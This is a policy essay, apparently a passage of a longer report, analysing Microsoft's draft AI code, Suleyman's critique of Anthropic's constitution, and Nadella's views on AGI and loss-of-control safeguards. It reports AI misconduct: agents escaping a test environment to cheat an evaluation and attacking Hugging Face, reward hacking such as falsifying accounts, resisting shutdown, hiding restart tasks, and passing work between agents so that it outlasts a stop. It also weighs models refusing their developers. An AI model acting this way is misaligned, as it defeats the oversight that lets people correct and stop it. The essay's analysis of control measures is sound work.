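Before publishing the draft, Microsoft consulted business leaders and experts in AI, law, ethics, philosophy, linguistics and public policy, and held focus groups with members of the public. The six-week public comment period would have ended on 26 October. Microsoft planned to publish what it learned and the revised Code, so the draft could still change before it affects any model.

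ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes several of the consultation questions. Microsoft asks how to be more concrete about "human flourishing", how situations with several agents affect its rules, and "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" The last is an unusually good question for a company to ask about its own rules, and the phrase "meaningfully violate" would be a reasonable answer.

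The question about several agents is overdue. Microsoft cites recent coordinated hacking by AI agents as a reason for urgency, though Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* observes that it doesn't name the attack on Hugging Face. Rules written for one model don't settle who is responsible when several cooperate. If one agent's permission expires at noon and it hands its unfinished work to another whose permission lasts until midnight, both agents obey their own stopping conditions, but the work continues after noon. A revised Code could close that gap by attaching permission to the task as well as to the agent.

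Microsoft also asks how it can "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping necessary safety constraints. This leaves the trade-off open, even though Microsoft says in the same document that it will give up some capability for control.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Two days after the draft appeared, Suleyman published an essay attacking the way Anthropic trains Claude. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay. Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which Suleyman says teaches the model to expect that "it may be conscious and deserving of independent agency". According to him, Claude then repeats these ideas persuasively in the first person. He calls this "an epistemic hall of mirrors" because he thinks the answers reflect Anthropic's assumptions and not an inner life.

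Suleyman argues that a model that believes it has welfare and rights may treat limits as an attack on them, and could then become impossible to control. Microsoft makes a milder claim about its own models, saying that training a system to imitate consciousness-like states "increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment", though it concedes that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled".

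The mechanism is plausible, since a model trained on text in which beings with rights resist oppression might act out the same story. Suleyman has no direct evidence for it, but an experiment is feasible. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one to describe itself as possibly conscious and the other as a tool, and give both the same chances to avoid shutdown. If the first copy resisted more often, Suleyman would have a strong case.

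Models can also resist control without any beliefs about welfare or rights. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Any system with a strong drive to finish a task has a reason to avoid being stopped. So even if Suleyman is right, Microsoft would have removed one motive for resistance and left a more common one in place.

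He also objects to a passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to feel free to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help the company. As a concern about control, this is the weaker of his complaints, because people keep control over a model that refuses a task as long as they can still correct it or switch it off. Microsoft also tells its own models to abandon a task that would break the Code.

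The companies do disagree about whether a model should ever refuse its developer because of its own ethical judgement. A model allowed to do this could mistakenly turn down legitimate work, including safety research, but without that freedom its safety depends entirely on the people who wrote its rules. Microsoft's approach is more predictable, because operators can read the reasons for a refusal in advance. Anthropic's offers some protection if the developer, or an employee with privileged access, asks for something harmful that no rule covers.

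Suleyman also has a commercial interest in the argument. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, but in June he said he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models. Customers who came to see Claude as hard to control might prefer Microsoft's models.

### The call for coordination and the White House accord

Suleyman used the publication of the Code to call on the leading laboratories to coordinate. He described the Hugging Face attack to Reuters as "a warning shot" and said it was a good time for everybody to "take a breath". *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Nadella had said Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". But in his interview with Herrera, Suleyman asked only for disclosure to third parties, a narrower request than a slowdown.

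Two days earlier, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further by committing his company to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Under the disclosure Suleyman describes, the company could choose what to hand over, whereas an evaluator working inside it can notice things it overlooked or preferred not to disclose. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had discussed giving evaluators such access for years. He said the obstacles were finding a neutral third party, defining the job, setting a date and working out the details with regulators.

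None of these difficulties prevents a company from disclosing information on its own. AI executives have suggested that an agreement to slow down might need government consent because of antitrust law, but a company can publish its own test results without any agreement with its competitors. Microsoft already has arrangements with the American and British government testers, and it could start by publishing the missing framework rating for MAI-Thinking-1.

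Suleyman declined to tell Herrera whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said was coming. On 29 September President Trump and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft is not on that list, and it is unclear from the list whether it declined or wasn't asked. The accord has no legal force, so signing it would not have bound Microsoft. But an external auditor is close to the responsible third party that Suleyman had called for two weeks earlier, and six of Microsoft's competitors and partners had agreed to one.

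## Nadella's doubts about AGI and what they explain

Nadella was absent from the White House lunch where the other companies signed the accord, as Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* noted. On 10 October, less than two weeks later, he published a post calling for independent audits and an "emergency brake" on AI models. He has a reputation as an AGI sceptic, which suggests an easy explanation for the framework's empty entry on loss of control. If the chief executive doesn't believe AGI is coming, his company has little reason to write thresholds for losing control of it.

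Someone who "doubts AGI" may doubt that the term has a clear meaning, that AGI is near, that it matters when a company declares it, or that people could lose control of AI. Nadella plainly doubts that the term is clear and that such declarations matter. There is less evidence that he thinks AGI is distant, and he has been taking loss of control more and more seriously.

### What counts as AGI

Nadella's best-known remarks on AGI come from *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked whether AI would ever automate everything a person can do on a computer, Nadella said he had "a problem with the definitions". This was a narrower objection than the description on the interview's web page, that he "doesn't believe in AGI".

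Nadella's reason was that cognitive labour keeps changing. AI might soon sort his email and leave him to review the three drafts that matter. It might later take over the reviewing too, but he expected a third kind of work to have appeared by then. Patel compared people to horses, which are still useful on some terrain although nobody employs millions of them.

Nadella's argument depends on how quickly AI learns new work. If a new kind of job appears every five years and AI needs two years to master it, people will always have something to do, but if AI needs only a week, they will have very little. Even if he is right about jobs, a system that could do all of today's cognitive work might be very hard to control.

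The history of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI supports his complaint about definitions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The companies needed a definition that was easier to check. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, they had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a fairly ordinary assistant with a billion subscribers might count as AGI, while a brilliant research system with few customers might not.

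### Economic growth and the verification panel

In the same interview, Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim that it had reached AGI. Benchmark hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. His own test was the world economy growing by 10 percent a year, though he also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for rich countries. At 10 percent, the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

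Patel objected that growth on this scale would probably require something like AGI. He put the world economy at about $100 trillion and total wages at about $60 trillion, so 10 percent growth would add $10 trillion a year, which would be hard to achieve unless AI did a large share of the work. Nadella didn't dispute this but replied that democracies can't remain stable if only capital earns a return, which he saw as another limit on how fast companies could deploy AI.

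If Patel is right, AGI would exist before the economy passed Nadella's test, possibly years before. The test is still useful for economics because it discourages companies from celebrating products that benefit nobody. It would be a poor safety signal, though Nadella didn't propose it as one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the world economy was growing at far less than 10 percent, and a company that waited for 10 percent growth before worrying about control would start far too late.

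Nadella's doubt about declarations of AGI also suited Microsoft's interests. Willison describes a long-standing clause between Microsoft and OpenAI under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. An announcement that Nadella considered economically meaningless could therefore have done Microsoft serious commercial harm.

The October 2025 agreement reduced that danger by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's licence for models and products didn't depend on the verdict and would include models built after AGI. The panel requirement in effect addressed Nadella's complaint about companies that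 certify their own AGI claims, although the announcement doesn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply.

The panel lost most of its purpose within six months, apparently without having judged a claim. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. The April amendment then made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead, "as far as I can tell".

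Microsoft's framework defines its levels by the tasks a model can do, such as a few hours of software engineering, and has never depended on anyone declaring AGI. If Nadella's impatience with the term influenced the framework, it would most likely show here. This approach is a good one because testers can check whether a model finishes a task, but might argue for years about whether it is generally intelligent.

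### Whether AGI is near

Nadella doesn't seem to have given a date for AGI. When Patel asked whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive, he talked about trust and the law. Patel also quoted Nadella's 2017 book, where Nadella wrote that people might be "birthing a new species" with no upper limit to its intelligence. Nadella replied that trust had to come before any claim that large. He noted that Suleyman had also used the term "new species", though Suleyman has since said that Microsoft isn't trying to create one.

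At the end of 2025, Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* reported a blog post in which Nadella said the industry was in the early stages of a long journey and described a "model overhang", meaning that AI's capabilities were growing faster than its effect on the world. This implies that models can already do more than people use them for, though it can sound like scepticism. Anyone who believes it has more reason to test for dangerous abilities, because ordinary use won't reveal them.

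He has been more sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a later interview in which the interviewer imagined a model that learned from every job it did across the economy and pooled the lessons. Nadella answered that if a single model saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match". But he said that no model was that dominant in practice and that in coding, for example, several competed.

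That answer is sensible about which company would win, but it doesn't cover the case in which several competing models each improve themselves. Competition could then make matters worse by pushing every company to loosen its limits. Nadella treated the scenario as one of market power, which is also the danger he has stressed most in public. In June 2026 he warned that AI dominance could "hollow out entire industries" and compared the moment to the early years of globalisation, as Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*. Microsoft hosts and sells many companies' models, so a world with no dominant model suits it.

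### Loss of control, from the courts to the emergency brake

In February 2025 Nadella told Patel that an AI takeoff "may be a real problem", but that it would reach the courts first. He argued that no one can deploy an AI system until someone accepts liability for it, and that no society would let a person escape blame by saying the AI did it. He also wanted computing power set aside for alignment research, close monitoring of running systems, and guarantees that an agent would stay inside its sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. When Patel pointed out that models could already search the web, Nadella said a company could still control what a model writes and where its code runs.

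Liability discourages careless deployment, but it is least effective against the largest harms. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to avoid the accident. The need for someone to accept liability before deployment also does not prevent accidents during testing. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been deployed.

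Nadella discussed that attack on the All-In podcast in mid-September 2026. In the transcript included in a Chinese article by 林 (2026), *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, he separated familiar engineering failures, such as badly configured containers, leaked access keys and missing monitoring, from the new problem of reward hacking by long-running agents, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was for. He conceded that scientists don't yet fully understand reward hacking. His example was an agent that falsifies a company's accounts after being told to improve its working capital. The article's introduction is less careful than the transcript and presents his view as being that AI's supposed safety hazards are just ordinary software bugs.

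He then compared the problem to a database that loses data. An engineer who finds such a bug stops everything and fixes it, and he thought the leading laboratories might have found bugs of that severity before outsiders did. The comparison is a good guide to stopping, but it is less helpful for deciding when to start again, because a database engineer can find the faulty code, correct it and rerun the test that failed. Less than four weeks later, Nadella wrote, as quoted by Financial Express, that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. After a fix, a developer can see that a model has stopped cheating on the tests it used to cheat on, but not whether it still has a tendency to cheat.

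The post of 10 October, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", went further. Security staff use "insider risk" for the danger that a trusted employee makes a serious mistake or starts working for someone else. Nadella wanted companies to treat every model as an insider risk, whether its weights are public or private. The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* quotes his main rule, "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start." He also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task at any time, and advised companies not to depend on a single model for critical decisions.

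The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan* (2026) identifies the assumption that a model is compromised as the main difference between his proposal and those of other executives. Nadella wanted the controls to sit outside the model and investigators to be able to reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's own account. This is containment in Suleyman's sense, since it has to work even if the model has bad aims. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out that Nadella's post stated a personal view and announced no company policy. The post also did not specify who would write the containment standards he called for.

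In November he gave alignment the same weight. "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt," he told the DealBook conference (Constantin 2026, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*). By then it was hard to call him a sceptic about the danger. But Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026, before he made any of these stronger statements, so they can't show what he thought when the company wrote the entry on loss of control. The 2025 interview is better evidence for that period. In it he accepted that the risk might be real, but expected courts and customers to keep out-of-control systems off the market.

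### How far he supports a slower pace

Nadella's support for slowing AI development is qualified. In a post on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slower pace, he welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal" (The Tribune, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems*, 2026). He also backed embedded evaluators, the outside testers whom Amodei and Altman had promised to admit to their companies, and wrote that AI which isn't helping humanity and under human control is "not worth pursuing". He made no commitment in the post about the pace of Microsoft's own work.

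In the same post he called for companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". When the All-In hosts asked him whether developers needed to slow down, he first talked about human control, then said the most important thing about pace was to spread the technology widely, according to 林's transcript. He liked the idea of embedded testers but warned that they must not end up sharing interests with the developers they test.

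These positions are compatible if developers slow the growth of capabilities while customers learn to use the ones that exist. The overhang makes this easier, because customers have yet to use much of what current models can do. His support for pacing may well be sincere, but he wasn't offering to give up very much, because the overhang also means that a pause at the frontier would hurt Microsoft less than it would hurt a company whose main product is the newest model.

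### Testing the argument from scepticism

The argument that Nadella's scepticism explains the framework has three steps:

1. Nadella doubts AGI.
2. Microsoft's framework reflects the views of its leaders.
3. That is why Microsoft left its entry on loss of control without levels.

The conclusion follows only if Nadella thought loss of control was unlikely or too far away to plan for, and the 2025 interview provides only a little evidence that he did. Doubting that AGI has a clear definition is not a reason to neglect loss of control, because an ordinary agent that hides a restart task is a problem whatever anyone calls it.

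The best evidence for the argument is a sentence that appears in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the framework. In it, Microsoft says the framework concentrates on abilities that could emerge in the "short-to-medium term" and leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research. Someone who regarded AGI as hype might well have written that. The 2026 entry on loss of control also consists of a promise to do research, which is how the company treats speculative risks.

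Yet Microsoft includes loss of control among its tracked capabilities, which it describes as abilities it believes could emerge in the short to medium term and threaten national security or public safety. Taken at its word, the company doesn't regard loss of control as speculative. The framework's first version is even harder to reconcile with the argument. Microsoft published it in the same month as Nadella's remark about benchmark hacking, and its autonomy scale already ran up to full automation of AI research. Few capabilities are more closely associated with AGI and takeoff, so if Microsoft had ignored whatever its sceptical chief executive found far-fetched, it would probably have left this one out.

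The pattern of missing levels also suggests an explanation other than Nadella's doubts. Harmful manipulation has no levels either, although worrying about AI that manipulates people at scale requires no belief in AGI. The three capabilities from 2025 all have levels, and the two from 2026 have none. The missing levels therefore match the age of the entries, not how futuristic the dangers sound.

It is also uncertain whether the leaders' views shaped the framework's text. There is no public evidence that Nadella shaped either version. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes, and the officers who approve releases are probably Smith and Scott. Suleyman, another of the company's leaders, had called containment a red line two months before the revision. If the framework simply reflected its leaders' views, his should have pushed it towards a stricter entry. The framework also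 didn't match Nadella's later opinions. In September 2026 he told the All-In hosts that customers should be able to read a model's whole chain of thought in human language, but seven months earlier Microsoft had deleted its only published reference to monitoring chains of thought.

The framework resembles Nadella's thinking in one place, its pause clause. The clause requires the company to stop when it finds a risk it can't mitigate, which is close to his rule for serious bugs. Both apply only once someone has found a problem. But the Seoul commitments already contained a similar promise, so the clause could have come from there instead.

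### Rival explanations

A shared industry template explains the framework's basic shape, which resembles that of other companies' policies. In the 2026 version, Microsoft says it contributes to and draws on reports, including one on risk taxonomy and thresholds, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. It also uses security levels from RAND, an American research institute, as a benchmark for protecting model weights. A template would explain the three original capabilities and the use of levels, but not the missing levels, because OpenAI and Google had published something more specific on loss of control by the time Microsoft revised its text.

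Legal compliance explains when Microsoft added loss of control to its framework, since the change log cites new law as the reason and the EU's Code of Practice lists both of the added risks. It doesn't explain why Microsoft didn't adopt the measurable tiers the Code calls for, though the company may have decided that none of the models it had built so far required them.

Microsoft's late start in frontier training would help to explain such a decision, because Suleyman's team was only three months old when the revision was made. To study how models evade control, researchers need models capable enough to try. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI had many such models of its own, while Microsoft relied largely on OpenAI's. Nadella's reasons for catching up seem to have been largely commercial. According to *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a June 2026 interview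 with Suleyman, a message that emerged in a trial showed Nadella saying he didn't want Microsoft "to be Intel and have OpenAI be Microsoft". He meant he didn't want Microsoft to supply the parts while another company owned the platform and took most of the value.

Microsoft's late start also doesn't fully explain why it has no levels for loss of control. It was even further behind in February 2025, when it published levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy without owning a frontier model. It could have drafted exploratory levels for loss of control in the same way.

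There are too few companies to separate the effect of a leader's beliefs from the effect of having stronger models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set out to build AGI, and both published criteria related to loss of control, which fits the argument from scepticism. But they also had stronger models and more experience of testing them than Microsoft did.

The law and the late start together are the most likely explanation. The law gave Microsoft a reason to add loss of control, and with no model that clearly needed a rating, nobody had an urgent reason to finish the entry. Nadella's scepticism may have made the delay easier to accept, but there is no direct evidence that it did. If the next revision includes levels for manipulation but again leaves loss of control blank, his scepticism will look like a more likely cause. If it fills in both or neither, the other explanations will remain more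 likely.

### Whether Nadella and Suleyman contradict each other

Most of their apparent disagreements disappear once it is clear which question each man is answering:

| Question | Nadella | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|
| What would show that AI had transformed the world? | Economic growth of 10 percent a year | AI that exceeds people at all tasks |
| Which danger does he stress most? | A few models absorbing everyone's knowledge, and since September 2026 also agents that behave like rogue insiders | AI that improves itself and escapes control |
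| Who should be able to stop a model? | The organisation that uses it | The developer, before release as well as after |
| When should development stop? | When a serious fault appears | Until there is proof of safety, in the December 2025 pledge |

Nadella can think AGI is a badly defined milestone and still think Microsoft should never build a system it can't control. Suleyman's pledges concern what a system can do, so they don't depend on the word AGI. They address a danger that could arise inside one laboratory, whereas Nadella's test measures the benefits of AI after it has spread.

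Nadella and Suleyman do differ on the burden of proof. If tests were inconclusive, Nadella's bug rule, like the pause clause, would let work continue because nobody had found a fault, while Suleyman's pledge would stop it. Nadella's October advice to assume that a model is compromised brings him closer to Suleyman, but he gave it to organisations that deploy models. It covers how to contain an existing model, not whether to refrain from building one.

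Continuous learning could divide Nadella and Suleyman more seriously. In his September post, Nadella argued that any company should be free to run its own "continuous learning loop" and to store what it knows in weights it controls, as Raj (2026) also reported in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*. He was arguing against dependence on a single supplier. People could supervise every round of such a loop, but some customers won't. Suppose a bank retrains its model each night on the day's transactions and nobody reviews the changes. The bank is in control by Nadella's standard, because it owns the loop and the weights, but Suleyman's 2023 standard treats a system that teaches itself without oversight as a warning sign. Nadella's October rules would let the bank record the model's actions and shut it down, but they don't require anyone to check what the model learned.
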